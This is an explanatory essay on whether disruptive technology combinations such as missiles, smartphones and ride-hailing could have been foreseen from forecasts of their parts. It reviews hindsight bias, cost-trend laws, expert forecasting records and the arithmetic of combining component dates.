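# Were disruptive combinations of technologies foreseeable from forecasts of their parts? Smartphones, ride-hailing, CRISPR and dangerous AI capabilities

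## What it means to foresee a combination

*Persistent Forecasting of Disruptive Technologies* (2010), which a US National Research Council committee of experts wrote for the American defence and intelligence agencies, argues that a technology often disrupts because of how it combines with other things. One of its examples is the intercontinental ballistic missile, which combines a rocket motor, a nuclear warhead and a guidance system. The report credits guidance with making the weapon effective. Without it, the missile could fly just as far and still miss a city.

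Many products that changed an industry, warfare or daily life combine several technologies. A smartphone joins a telephone, a small computer, a touch screen and a mobile data connection. A ride-hailing app such as Uber joins smartphones, satellite positioning, digital maps and card payment. Engineers and market analysts regularly forecast parts like these, often years ahead and with numerical estimates. It is much less clear whether anyone could have used those forecasts to predict the combined product, when it would arrive, or its effects, such as what Uber would do to taxi drivers. The same question now applies to artificial intelligence, because developers connect their models to software tools and computer networks, and the connected system can do things that the model alone cannot.

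### Parts and wholes

A *component* is a technology that is part of a larger product, such as the guidance system in a missile. A component can itself have components, as a guidance system has gyroscopes, accelerometers and a computer. A *combination* is a product or capability that people make by joining components, and that no component provides alone. A *disruption* is a large and fairly fast change that a new product or capability causes in an industry, in security or in daily life.

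A *component forecast* is a dated prediction of the price, performance or availability of one part. One example is "Guidance will bring a warhead within five miles of its target by 1960." The prediction "By 1960 one country will be able to destroy another's cities within the hour" is not a component forecast, because it concerns the whole weapon and its use.

A *threshold* is the level of price or performance that a part must reach before the combination works. The *feasibility date* is the date on which the last necessary part crosses its threshold. The National Research Council gives an example of a demanding threshold, in which a battery on sale must beat petrol in energy per unit of mass, energy per unit of volume and price per unit of energy. Thresholds are hard to set because they depend on the other parts. A missile can miss by more if its warhead destroys a wider area, so nobody could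 have said how accurate missile guidance had to be without also forecasting the warhead.

The definition of disruption refers to the speed of change once it starts, but the wait beforehand can be very long. Engineers developed the fundamentals of the Internet in the 1960s, yet almost three decades passed before it opened to commercial use, and the National Research Council credits the web browser with making it disruptive. The Council's committee dates the microcomputer to 1970 and recalls that many supposed experts dismissed the personal computer as a fad until VisiCalc, the first important spreadsheet program, appeared. In both cases the disruption depended on a later piece of software, so a forecaster who followed only the hardware would have gotten the date badly wrong.

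### Invention as recombination

The idea that new things are combinations of old ones predates technology forecasting. In 1911 the Austrian economist Joseph Schumpeter built a theory of economic development on it, describing innovation as carrying out "new combinations". To produce, he wrote, "means to combine materials and forces within our reach" (quoted in RealClearMarkets' *Joseph Schumpeter 2.0*, 2010). Kurz (2012), in *Schumpeter's new combinations*, finds the phrase "new combinations" in the third volume of Marx's *Capital*, and the underlying idea in Adam Smith, who wrote that people whose trade is observation can therefore combine "the powers of the most distant and dissimilar objects".

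Schumpeter also separated invention from innovation. He argued that an invention has almost no economic relevance until an entrepreneur brings it to market, and that inventors often lack the talent for picking the ones that will sell. A forecaster who correctly predicts that engineers will build something can therefore still be wrong about whether anyone will want it.

The economist W. Brian Arthur extended the idea from firms to technology as a whole in his book *The Nature of Technology* (2009). His usual example is the triode, a vacuum tube with three electrodes, which he discusses at length in *What is Technology and How Does it Evolve?* Lee de Forest hoped the triode would amplify weak radio signals, but it did not do so on its own. In 1911 and 1912 several engineers, including de Forest, combined it with other circuit parts to make a working amplifier. A slightly different arrangement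 of standard parts gave an oscillator, which made modern radio transmitters possible. In another circuit the triode worked as a switch, and engineers built logic circuits from such switches and early computers from the logic circuits. All this took about four decades. Arthur considers penicillin a possible exception, since it began with a natural effect that Alexander Fleming noticed, but he answers that a working medicine still required existing methods to isolate, purify and produce the substance.

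Arthur's thesis that every technology combines earlier ones helps forecasters less than it seems to, because failed technologies combine earlier ones too. Knowing that the parts exist does not tell a forecaster which combination will succeed. Arthur writes in *Where Darwin doesn't fit* that all future technologies will derive from present ones "though we cannot say exactly how". He and his colleague Wolfgang Polak tested the idea with a computer program that started with one simple logic circuit, wired copies together at random, and kept any result that met an item on a list of needs. Most of the combinations met none, but after about a quarter of a million steps the program had produced an 8-bit adder, the basis of a simple calculator, by way of simpler useful circuits. When Arthur and Polak took the simpler needs off the list, the complex circuits never appeared. The order in which useful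 intermediate products arrive therefore matters, and a list of available parts does not contain that order.

### The council's signs of disruption

The National Research Council's committee drew ten signs of possible disruption from past cases. A forecaster should ask whether a technology:

- provides a capability at a level that was not available before;
- combines with other technologies so that they strengthen one another;
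- grows out of the meeting of technologies that seemed unrelated;
- disrupts a workforce, a society or an economy when it joins several existing technologies;
- leads to products with qualities that existing users may not have valued until then;
- requires users to change their behaviour significantly;
- breaks with the usual patterns of product and technology in a way that gives a competitive edge;
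- improves the value to the user exponentially;
- makes an industry grow, or creates a new one, for instance by being dramatically cheaper and more convenient;
- becomes mainstream in a region, a country or a community.

The second, third and fourth signs are directly about combining technologies. Elsewhere, the committee goes further and says that the most disruptive effects often come from joining two or more well-understood technologies. Its examples include smartphones, personal computers, digital photography and improvised explosive devices.

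The list is a weak forecasting tool. Some signs, such as becoming mainstream, describe a disruption that is already under way. The signs about combination don't identify which technologies will combine, which is what a forecaster most needs to know. The signs also don't separate successes from failures very well. The Segway, a self-balancing electric vehicle that its promoters expected to transform personal mobility, offered a new capability and required people to change how they travelled. Police and security firms adopted it, but consumers did not. The committee attributes this to people seeing walking or cycling as healthier.

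### Four tests

"They saw it coming" can mean several things, so it helps to check any historical case against four separate tests of what people had foreseen before the event.

| Test | What somebody must have foreseen | In the case of the missile |
|---|---|---|
| Parts | The price, performance or availability of the components | Rocket range, warhead weight, accuracy of guidance |
| Product | That people would join these parts for this use | A guided rocket that carries a nuclear warhead between continents |
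| Date | When the combination would first work or reach users | The year of the first successful long-range flight |
| Effects | What would change, and for whom | Warning of an attack shrinks from hours to minutes |

People can know how well a technology performs without foreseeing how it will be used. The US Department of Defense built the satellite positioning system GPS and knew its performance better than anyone, yet the National Research Council lists uses that its creators never imagined, including locators for pets and Alzheimer's patients, and navigation on mobile phones. A novelist, on the other hand, may predict a technology's effects correctly but get its parts wrong.

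The product test needs a strict reading, because otherwise vague forecasts would pass it. "Computers will become smaller and more personal" fits a pocket calculator as well as a smartphone. A description should name the use and at least the main parts. The date test is a matter of degree. A two-year error is a good result for a forecast made fifteen years ahead, but in a forecast made three years ahead it may have led a company to lose its market.

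### Imagined, implied or forecast

People arguing about whether a product was foreseen tend to conflate three claims: that somebody imagined it, that it followed from forecasts of its components made at the time, and that somebody gave it a probability and a date. Each claim needs different evidence and supports different conclusions.

Imagining a future technology is easy. The National Research Council advises forecasters to collect "wild cards", meaning unlikely ideas with a large potential impact, from science fiction, television and films. Some of these stories come true, but a great many do not, and they seldom include a date. The Council's "visions", such as the end of the petrol engine in passenger cars, are also acts of imagination.

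To say that a product followed from component forecasts is to say that a reader with the published forecasts and the right thresholds could have worked out the feasibility date, even if nobody did. Anyone who works it out today already knows which parts to pick, but a forecaster at the time did not, and a hundred components allow 4,950 pairs and 161,700 groups of three. So the claim holds up only if there was also a visible reason to join these particular parts, usually a need that people already felt. The committee also considers forecasting future problems and threats just as important as forecasting the technologies that might answer them.

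A later reader can score a forecast only if it gives a probability and a date, and even then a single outcome shows little about whether the probability was right. The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff, in a paper discussed below, asks who could refute someone who says there was a 7 per cent chance of nuclear war in the 1960s. Because no such war happened, the only estimate we know to be wrong is 100 per cent. A large set of forecasts is easier to judge, because about a fifth of the events that a good forecaster puts at 20 per cent should happen.

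### Rules of evidence

Only documents dated before the event can show that somebody foresaw it. Later memoirs and interviews cannot, even honest ones, because people can misremember what they expected. Before President Nixon's visit to China in 1972, Fischhoff and Beyth asked people how likely various results were, such as a meeting with Mao. After the trip, they asked the same people to recall their answers. Bernstein et al. (2016) recount that participants who had thought the meeting unlikely later remembered thinking it likely.

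Psychologists call this *hindsight bias*, the tendency of people who know an outcome to think it was easier to predict than it really was. *Hindsight Bias* (Roese and Vohs, 2012) distinguishes three levels: a false memory of one's own forecast ("I said it would happen"), a belief that the outcome was inevitable ("it had to happen"), and a belief that one could have foreseen it ("I knew it would happen"). Dated documents guard against the false memory but do much less against the sense of inevitability, which can affect how a historian reads the documents.

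People tend to judge an outcome as having been more probable once they are told it happened. In a classic experiment from 1975, reprinted in *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (Fischhoff, 2003), students in Israel read short accounts of unfamiliar events, such as the war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal that began in 1814. Each account had four possible outcomes. Some students were not told the result, while others were told that one of the four had occurred, which for most of them was false. All of them then judged how probable each outcome had been, given the account. Among English-speaking students, those who did not know the result put the probability of a British victory at 33.8 per cent, and those told that the British had won put it at 57.2 per cent. In all 24 such comparisons across the versions of the experiment, students who were told an outcome judged it more probable than those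 who were not, by 10.8 percentage points on average.

The students' beliefs about who had won also affected how they judged the evidence. One sentence in the account said that British officers learned caution only after sharp reverses. A Hebrew-speaking group who believed that the British had won rated its relevance at 5.78 on a seven-point scale, while a group who believed that the Gurkhas had won rated it at 4.11. Fischhoff quotes Roberta Wohlstetter, who studied the missed warnings before Pearl Harbor: "After the event, of course, a signal is always crystal clear." Readers of old technology forecasts face a similar problem. Once smartphones exist, a paragraph from the 1990s about touch screens looks like a clear sign, and readers overlook the surrounding pages about products that never came.

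The size of hindsight bias is still open to some argument. Guilbault, Bryant and colleagues (2004), in *A Meta-Analysis of Research on Hindsight Bias*, combined 95 studies and found a modest but real average effect of 0.39 standard deviations. Replications of Fischhoff's own experiment have had mixed results. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in a public register of replications, records a success in 2021 with 890 participants and an effect of 0.60, followed by failures in 2024 and 2025. The wider literature supports the bias better than that one design does.

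Knowing about hindsight bias does not remove it. The closest parallel is in patent law, where a court must often decide whether an invention that joins known parts was obvious when the inventor made it. *Patently Non-Obvious* (Mandel, 2006) tested such decisions in an experiment and found a strong hindsight effect, which jury instructions with an explicit warning did not reduce. *Fifty Years of Hindsight Bias Research (2025)* also finds that warnings in general do not reduce the bias, and suggests that helping people to reconstruct past perspectives might work better. Roese and Vohs recommend considering other explanations for the outcome, and they report that a better story produces a stronger bias. A story as good as "they had the rocket, they had the warhead, and then they got the guidance" could therefore mislead someone judging an old forecast. A fair reader should go through the whole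 forecast, count the misses along with the hit, and ask what else the same parts could have become.

The National Research Council notes that companies keep many research programmes confidential, so dated public documents can understate what the people building a product expected. An absence of public forecasts therefore shows little more than that outsiders had no warning.

The choice of cases distorts the picture in the opposite direction. Smartphones, ride-hailing, CRISPR gene editing (a method for changing DNA at a chosen place), ransomware (malicious software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays) and armed hobby drones all arrived and mattered. Even if somebody predicted each of the five, that would not give the *base rate*, which is how often something happens among all the cases in which it could have happened. Here the relevant cases are all the combinations that people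 predicted with similar confidence, including the forgotten ones. The Segway and cold fusion, the supposed release of nuclear energy at ordinary temperatures, are failures that people remember. Cold fusion failed because the science was wrong. The National Research Council says that such failures can teach forecasters as much as the successes do, but they leave fewer traces, and no one has a full list of them. Five successes can show whether foresight was possible and which of the four tests people tended to fail, but not how far to trust the next confident prediction.

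## How well the parts are forecast, and what that says about the product

To work out when a combination becomes feasible, a forecaster needs a date for each of its parts. Forecasters get these dates mainly by extending past trends in cost or performance, or by asking experts. Several research teams have compared both kinds of forecast with what happened. Single parts turn out to be fairly predictable, but a prediction is less reliable when it needs four or five such forecasts to come true together.

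### Moore's law and Wright's law

Gordon Moore, who later ran the chip maker Intel, predicted that the number of transistors on a chip would double about every two years. Economists now use "Moore's law" more widely, for any technology whose cost falls by a constant percentage each year:

cost after t years = starting cost × e^(−rt)

Here r is the yearly rate of decline. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, estimated r for 66 technologies and found a statistically clear improvement in 53. The rates vary widely, as some examples from their data show.

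| Technology | Average fall in cost per year | Years for the cost to halve |
|---|---|---|
| DNA sequencing | 57% | 0.8 |
| Hard disks | 44% | 1.2 |
| Transistors | 39% | 1.4 |
| Laser diodes | 30% | 1.9 |
| Solar panels | 10% | 7 |
| Cars (US) | 8% | 9 |
| Milk (US) | 2% | 35 |

Theodore Wright proposed a different rule in 1936, based on the cost of building aeroplanes. In his version the cost depends on how many units the industry has made so far, whatever the year:

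cost = B × x^(−w)

Here x is cumulative output, the number of units made to date, and B and w are constants that the forecaster estimates from past data. Each doubling of x multiplies the cost by 2^(−w), so the cost falls by the same share each time, which is 20 per cent if w is 0.32. At that rate, a product that costs $100 when the industry has made a thousand units will cost $80 at two thousand, $64 at four thousand and $51 at eight thousand. Ford's Model T followed this pattern quite well, according to *Historical Costs of Coal-Fired Electricity and Implications for the Future* (2010). The usual explanation is that people learn by doing.

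Wright's law and Moore's law are hard to tell apart in most data, even though a society can speed up progress by producing more under Wright's law and can only wait under Moore's. *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (Nagy, Farmer and colleagues, 2013) confirmed Sahal's earlier explanation, which is that output itself tends to grow exponentially. If cumulative output doubles every three years and the cost falls by 10 per cent a year, the cost falls by 27 per cent with each doubling, and both laws fit the same history.

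Moore's law is easier to use for predicting when a technology will reach a certain cost. Wright's law gives the cost at a certain output, so the forecaster must also predict how fast output will grow and decide whose output to count. A maker of electrolysers, the machines that split water to make hydrogen, may learn from every electrolyser in the world or only from those of its own type in its own country. *The structure of technological learning*, a study of these machines, shows that different reasonable choices lead to materially different cost forecasts even with the same learning rate.

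### How fast the errors grow

A curve that fits the past well may still forecast badly, so researchers test it with a *hindcast*, a forecast made with only the data available at a past date and checked against what happened. Nagy and colleagues tested six formulas this way on 62 technologies, from chemicals to computer memory, with between 10 and 39 years of data each. Wright's law did best, with Moore's law close behind. A formula that combined the two fitted the past well but made such large and erratic errors on later years that they dropped it from the comparison.

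The errors grew steadily with the *horizon*, the number of years between a forecast and its target date. Nagy and colleagues forecast that household solar electricity would cost 6 cents per kilowatt-hour in 2020, with an expected range of 3 to 12 cents, and 2 cents in 2030, with a range of 0.4 to 11. The upper end of the range falls by only 1 cent, so a planner who needed electricity below 10 cents could not have been sure of it for either date.

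Farmer and Lafond worked out why errors grow as they do. They treat each year's change in cost as the average decline plus a random shock, and assume that the shocks accumulate instead of cancelling out. If a forecaster estimates the average decline from n past years and looks h years ahead, the average squared error then grows in proportion to

h + h²/n

The h term comes from the accumulated shocks, and the h²/n term comes from estimating the rate of decline from only a few years of data. With five years of data, the typical error 20 years ahead is about nine times the error one year ahead. Sixteen years of data would cut the 20-year error by about a third.

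They checked the formula with 6,391 hindcasts on the 53 technologies, at horizons of up to 20 years. The errors grew in the predicted way, but the squared errors were about twice as large as the simple version of the formula implied, because a year of unusually fast progress tends to follow another. With a correction for this, the predicted errors matched the real ones well. A planner can therefore give a forecast with probabilities. Solar panels cost 82 cents per watt in 2013, and Farmer and Lafond gave a probability of about 5 per cent that they would cost as much or more in 2030. Their middle estimate was about 15 cents, with a 95 per cent chance that the price would be between about 2 cents and $1.20.

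These hindcasts make the method look slightly better than it is. Farmer and Lafond left out 13 technologies with no clear improvement, but they judged improvement on each technology's whole history, so a forecaster in the past could not have known which ones to leave out. One of the 13 is nuclear electricity in the United States, which became more expensive over the period studied. Experts also forecast its cost badly, with estimates that for decades were too low by a factor of about three.

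Choosing a better formula would not help much. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) reports that when Moore's law forecasts too high or too low, Wright's law usually errs in the same direction and by a similar amount. Trends do seem to forecast better than experts, at least for energy costs. *Experience rates of current and future geothermal power technologies* describes a 2021 test by Meng and colleagues in which experience curves (which include Wright's law) were more accurate than experts. Many published projections are still too pessimistic about solar panels and batteries, according to *Clean technology cost projections*.

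### From a price to a date

The halving times in the table convert an error in price into an error in years, which is what matters for the feasibility date. If a price forecast is too low by a factor of two, a transistor will reach its threshold about 1.4 years later than forecast, and a solar panel seven years later.

This alone would make the dates of fast-improving parts much easier to forecast, but Farmer and Lafond also found that the faster a technology improves, the more its cost varies around its trend, and the two effects largely cancel. Their equations imply that, for a part with ten years of past data, the standard deviation of the crossing date is about two years when the threshold is three years away, and five or six years when it is ten years away. These figures are roughly the same for parts that improve by 10 or 40 per cent a year, but about twice as large for a part that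 improves by only 2 per cent.

A forecaster who extends a good trend can say quite a lot about the next three years. For a date ten years away, the margin of error is at least five years either way, even if the forecaster has set the threshold correctly.

### The record of experts

In 1967 the futurists Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener published a list of 100 technical innovations that they considered very likely before 2000. Albright (2002), in *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, asked eight technologists and futurists to rate the predictions on a five-point scale, from remarkable ones that had come true to baffling ones. Muehlhauser (2016), in *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from "The Year 2000"*, reports that about 45 of the 100 passed. The judges gave high marks to cheap worldwide communication, the widespread use of computers in business, and satellite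 broadcasts direct to homes. They gave the lowest marks to human hibernation and mining with nuclear explosives.

Whether 45 per cent is a good score depends on how confident Kahn and Wiener were. They wrote that they would probably agree with 90 to 95 per cent of the estimates. Muehlhauser infers from this, and from a shorter list they labelled "less likely", that they expected nearly all of the 100 to happen. If so, they were badly overconfident.

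*An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* (Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues, 2013) used a stricter test on a larger and more varied set. According to New Space Economy's *Bryce Tech Forecasting Retrospective Analysis and What It Says About Predicting Technology* (2026), the work grew out of a US Department of Defense project in which analysts extracted 2,279 forecasts from 300 documents and were able to check the outcomes of 1,055. A forecast succeeded only if the event happened within 30 per cent of the forecast's horizon on either side of the predicted date. For example, an event forecast in 2000 for 2010 had to happen between 2007 and 2013. About 38 or 39 per cent of forecasts up to ten years ahead succeeded. For forecasts of eleven years or more, the rate was 14 per cent, even though the margin grows with the horizon.

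Fye and colleagues compared nine features of the forecasts and found that only the method and the time horizon had a statistically significant influence on accuracy. Experts were best at predicting whether something would happen, and quantitative methods were best at predicting when. They also found that forecasts put events too late as often as too early, so a planner cannot improve a forecast date by adding a few years.

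Kott and Perconti (2018), in *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon*, reached a much more favorable result. They took 81 statements about ground warfare around 2020 from five 1990s sources, one of them a novel by an army intelligence officer. Ten senior US Army scientists judged whether each technology existed, giving partial credit where it partly did. The mean score was 0.76.

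The gap between 14 and 76 per cent comes mostly from how the studies judged success. Kott and Perconti counted a technology as correctly forecast if, by 2020, anyone in the world had built and tested a working system, offered one for sale or used one experimentally. They would count a weapon that appeared ten years early as a success, whereas Fye and colleagues would count it as a failure. Kott and Perconti also left out statements too vague to judge and removed hedges such as "if research goes well". Their result is therefore good evidence that military writers of the 1990s knew what engineers were likely to build, but poor evidence that they knew when.

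### Fifty years of Japanese surveys

Japan has the longest continuous record. About every five years since 1971, its government has asked large panels of experts when they expect hundreds of specific developments to happen. The surveys use the Delphi method, which the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, proposed in the 1950s for forecasting how technology would affect warfare (Tsai, Berleant and colleagues, *Quantitative Technology Forecasting*, 2023). The experts answer the same questionnaire at least twice. Before the second round they see a summary of everyone's answers, and many then move theirs towards the middle.

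Yokoo (2011), in *Have Past Foresight exercises been able to correctly indicate future directions?*, reports that expert panels judged about 70 per cent of the topics in the first five surveys to have come true, in full or in part, by 2009. The share that came true in full was lower. *Study about the realization rate of the Delphi survey*, a later Japanese analysis, reports how much of each survey had come true about 20 years after it took place.

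| Survey | Year of assessment | Fully realized | Partly realized | Not realized |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1971 | 1989 | 28% | 36% | 36% |
| 1977 | 1994 | 21% | 63% | 16% |
| 1982 | 1999 | 20% | 51% | 29% |
| 1987 | 2004 | 16% | 55% | 29% |
| 1992 | 2009 | 10% | 58% | 32% |

The share of full successes fell from 28 to 10 per cent, but the experts did not necessarily get worse, because the questions changed. Later surveys asked more often whether scientists would explain something or whether a technology would come into wide use. Wide use depends on society as well as on engineers, and judges tend to mark such topics as partly realized. The difference between partly and fully realized matters a great deal for a combination, because a partly realized part may be well below the threshold the combination needs.

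The assessors did not compare the predicted years with the actual ones, so we can learn little from the surveys about how accurate the dates were. Some were far off. The 1977 panel expected doctors to have a way of preventing the spread of cancer by 1993. Each later survey gave a later date, and the ninth, in 2009, predicted that a method would be in general use in 2032. In the 1997 survey, experts predicted that livestock would be cloned from body cells in 2015. Scientists announced Dolly, a sheep cloned this way, just after the experts had answered. Yokoo notes that the method is poorly suited to forecasting such breakthroughs, because it reports the middle opinion and leaves out the few people who may have known better.

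### Which fields did well

Forecasts about information technology did best in all of these studies. Albright's judges marked about 80 per cent of the forecasts on computers and communication as correct, and no more than 50 per cent in any other field. Kott and Perconti found a mean score of 0.87 for forecasts about technologies that gather or process information and 0.65 for those with physical effects, such as weapons, armour and vehicles. In Japan, information technology had a high share of full successes, while transport and energy had low ones.

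Albright attributes this to steady trends in the underlying parts, which were already visible in 1967. Falling costs also let more people experiment, which kept the trend going. Kott and Perconti think the reasons are far from obvious. Albright's account fits the work on cost trends, but it may be incomplete, because solar panels also had a steady trend and forecasters have often been wrong about them.

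Biology, by contrast, moved faster than experts expected. In the Japanese survey of 1992, experts expected 46 of the life science topics to be realized only after 2010. By the end of 2009, judges considered 29 of them fully or partly realized.

All these percentages have limits, which Muehlhauser (2019) sets out in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* He concluded that very little can be learned from most past forecasts about how far ahead people can see. Many are vague. A 1964 forecast of "a central data storage facility with wide access" could describe a library's computer or the entire Internet. Few forecasters gave probabilities, and there is usually no simple method to compare their forecasts with, so a high score may only mean that the forecasts were easy. The difference between fields is probably more trustworthy than any single percentage, because it appears in studies with different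 judges, dates and tests.

None of the scores count the technologies that appeared without a forecast. Kott and Perconti call this a far more profound limitation than any problem with their judges. Funk (2017), in *Assessing public forecasts to encourage accountability*, tried to measure such misses by looking up sales, mostly for 2015, of the 40 "breakthrough technologies" that *MIT Technology Review* chose between 2001 and 2005. Only four had passed $10 billion. Eight technologies introduced since then that the magazine had never listed had also passed $10 billion, including smartphones, cloud computing, tablets and e-books.

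The magazine's lists included many research fields, such as metabolomics and quantum wires, but the successes it missed were products. Funk argues that these products became affordable as known parts improved, chiefly chips, memory, displays and Internet connections, so anyone who tracked the parts could have foreseen the products. His evidence for this is weaker than his evidence for the misses, because he started from successful products and looked back for the trends behind them, without listing the failed products that the same trends would have suggested. The 2015 cut-off also matters, because he put natural language processing between $1 billion and $5 billion and set "universal translation" aside as too vague to measure years before chatbots made both common.

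### Adding up the parts

Suppose that a product needs four parts and nothing else. Its feasibility date is then the latest of their four dates:

feasibility date = max(date 1, date 2, date 3, date 4)

Suppose also that a careful forecaster has a median date of 2010 for each part, with a standard deviation of two years. Judging from the work of Farmer and Lafond, that is about as accurate as a trend forecast can be three years ahead. The right forecast for the product would also be 2010 only if the errors in the four dates were identical.

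Each of the four parts has a 50 per cent chance of being ready by 2010. If the errors are independent, meaning that a delay in one part doesn't change the chance of a delay in the others, the chance that all four are ready by then is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5, or about 6 per cent. The expected date of the last part is about 2012, because the largest of four independent draws from a bell curve is on average 1.03 standard deviations above the middle, or 2.06 years here. A planner who wants 90 per cent confidence that all four are ready has to wait until almost 2014.

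If the errors are perfectly correlated, all four parts are early or late by the same amount. There is in effect only one date to forecast, and the chance that all four are ready by 2010 is 50 per cent. The errors for real parts usually fall between this case and full independence.

| How the four errors are related | Chance that all are ready by 2010 | Expected date of the last part |
|---|---|---|
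| Independent | 6% | 2012.1 |
| Correlation of 0.5 | 20% | 2011.5 |
| Perfectly correlated | 50% | 2010.0 |

Processors, memory and camera sensors all depend on progress in chip-making, so errors in forecasting them should be strongly related. Batteries and government licences for radio frequencies depend on other things. Forecasting the whole product therefore requires knowing what the parts have in common as well as when each will be ready, and published forecasts of single parts seldom include what they have in common.

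The delay grows with the number of parts and with the uncertainty of each. If there were ten independent parts with the same dates, the last would be ready about three years late on average, and the chance of having them all by 2010 would be one in a thousand. With four parts and a standard deviation of five years, which is typical of forecasts ten years ahead, the expected delay is five years. Even if all four forecasts are right on average, a reader who takes their common date as the product's date will expect the product too early.

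The effect almost disappears when one part is far behind the others. If three parts have a median of 2004 and the fourth has a median of 2010, the chance that all are ready by 2010 is again about 50 per cent, and the forecaster can ignore the first three. So component forecasts are often most useful for showing which part of a product is the bottleneck.

Some parts never arrive. Kott and Perconti's scores give a rough estimate of how much this matters, if each score is read as the chance that a forecast part will exist by its deadline and if the errors are independent. A product made of four information technologies would then have a 57 per cent chance of having all its parts by the deadline (0.87 to the fourth power), and a product made of four physical technologies would have an 18 per cent chance.

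A product can also arrive earlier than forecasts of its listed parts suggest, because more than one part can often provide the same function. Respondents to the Japanese survey of 1992 expected navigation instruments with a fibre-optic gyroscope to be widespread in cars by 2004. The judges marked this as unrealized because another technology had taken its place. If each of the four functions in the example had two independent candidates, each with a median of 2010, the chance that every function was available by 2010 would rise from 6 to 32 per cent. Forecasters who list only one part for each function will therefore tend to date the product too late, which may partly offset the error of taking the parts' common date as the product's date.

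### What the sum leaves out

The calculation assumes that the list of parts is complete. People who write such a list before the product exists will often miss something, such as the spreadsheet for the personal computer. A missing part makes the calculated date too early, and the forecasts of the listed parts don't reveal the mistake.

It also assumes that joining the parts takes no time. Clayton Christensen, a business researcher at Harvard, explained in 1992 why joining them can be the hard step. His two-part article on disk drives, *Exploring the Limits of the Technology S-Curve*, separated component technology, such as a better recording head, from architectural technology, the way the components fit together. Established companies were good at developing better components, but newcomers more often led when the architecture changed, as in the moves from 14-inch drives to 8-inch and then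 5.25-inch ones. The smaller drives mostly used components that already worked. At first they stored less than buyers of large computers wanted, so they were sold to makers of new kinds of machine, such as minicomputers and desktop computers.

Even accurate forecasts of recording density would not have predicted this change, and a chart of storage per drive would have made the small drives look like a step backwards. *A brief history of the future of manufacturing* (Youtie, Shapira and colleagues, 2007) reviewed five decades of American manufacturing forecasts and found that the integration technologies of the 1980s fell short of expectations. The Internet spread far faster in the 1990s than forecasters had expected.

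A company can shorten the delay from integration by starting to design before the last part is ready. If designing the example product takes two years and every company waits for the parts, it reaches users in about 2014. A company that trusts the forecasts and starts in 2010 can have it on sale in 2012. Starting early is risky, since the parts may arrive late or differ from what the designers planned for.

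Forecasts of the parts also leave out demand. The judges of the Japanese surveys marked some topics, such as electronic newspapers broadcast by satellite, as unrealized because few people needed them. People did come to read newspapers on screens, but through the web. Demand can also exceed expectations. The success of mobile telephones astonished even some of the people promoting them, according to *The manifold problems of technology forecasting*.

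The effects of a technology are even harder to forecast. *The accuracy of technological forecasts, 1890–1940* (Wise, 1976) compared American predictions from those decades with later events. Fewer than half had come true or were coming true, and predictions about the effects of technology were significantly less accurate than those about the technology itself. Technical expertise hardly improved accuracy, and expertise in the specific field did not improve it at all. Of the four tests, component forecasts therefore address the parts directly and the date with a wide margin, but they give no particular help with effects.

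### The pocket reading machine

One forecast looks like a success for the method. In *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999), the American inventor Ray Kurzweil predicted that in 2009 blind people would have cheap, palm-sized machines that read books, signs and displays aloud. In 2006 his company and the US National Federation of the Blind released a hand-held reader that combined a digital camera with a pocket computer, using software that recognized print and produced speech. A mobile phone version followed in 2008.

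The forecast does well on the tests of the product and the date. It names the use and the size of the machine, the book is dated seven years before the launch, and the product arrived before 2009. Only the price was wrong, since the first model cost about $3,500. The case also suits the method unusually well, because the hardware was electronics with long, steady trends, and blind people's need for the machine was obvious and did not depend on fashion.

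Kurzweil was also in an unusual position to make the forecast come true. He had introduced a much larger reading machine in 1976, so he knew the thresholds from experience, and his own company did the integration. He has since said that he timed the software project by hardware trends. If he remembers accurately, the forecast passes the National Research Council's proposed test of whether decisions turned out better with a forecast than they would have without it. It does not show that an outsider with the same component forecasts would have reached the same date, and it is one correct prediction from a book that made a great many predictions for 2009.

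## Predicting which technologies will be combined

A forecaster has to predict which four parts will be combined before combining their dates. That prediction is hard because the number of possible combinations grows much faster than the number of parts. With n parts there are n(n − 1)/2 possible pairs and n(n − 1)(n − 2)/6 possible groups of three. Doubling the number of parts raises the number of pairs about fourfold and the number of groups of three about eightfold.

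Doctors face this problem when they treat a disease with several drugs at once. In *The mathematical structure of innovation*, Fink and Teimouri (2019) used data on 901 drugs and 1,363 known combination treatments. Those drugs allow 405,450 pairs and about 121 million groups of three. Even if every known treatment were a pair, they would make up only about one in 300 possible pairs.

### Recombination in the patent record

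Patents are a long record of which technologies inventors have combined. When the US Patent Office grants a patent, an examiner marks it with one or more codes for the technologies that make it new. *Invention as a Combinatorial Process* (Youn, Bettencourt and colleagues, 2014) analysed the codes on patents from 1790 to 2010 and found that 77 per cent of the patents had at least two. Nearly half of nineteenth-century patents had only one code, compared with about 12 per cent now.

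Since about 1870 the patent office has added new technology codes much more slowly than it has granted patents, so most inventors work with technologies the office already recognizes. About 60 per cent of new patents contain a combination of codes that no earlier patent had, and the rest reuse an old one. This split has stayed almost constant for two centuries.

The patent office has about 161,000 codes, which allow about 13 billion pairs, and inventors have used only a tiny fraction of the possible combinations. They reuse combinations, which would almost never happen if they searched at random. They also tend to stay within one field. In about half of recent patents with several codes, all the codes belong to one of 474 broad classes. A forecaster can therefore concentrate on combinations that resemble existing ones.

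The patent record is less useful for whole products. American law limits a patent to one invention, and Youn and colleagues explain that a company can therefore patent the many components of a jet engine but not the engine. The codes also describe only what is new in an invention. So the record shows how engineers build better parts, but it may contain little about a product like a ride-hailing app, which joins many parts that already work.

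### Products that become parts

Fink and Teimouri studied what happens when a finished product becomes part of another. GPS consists of atomic clocks, satellites and receivers, each of which has parts of its own. Without these ready-made units, an engineer would have to build GPS from at least 13 components. An engineer designing an earthquake monitor can now treat GPS as a single part.

They illustrate the effect with three children who each scoop the same number of Lego pieces from a box. The first has ordinary bricks. The second has glued together pieces that often go together, such as wheels and axles, and can build the most toys. The third has also glued together pieces that only sometimes go together, and builds the fewest because many of the glued pieces belong to toys the child cannot finish.

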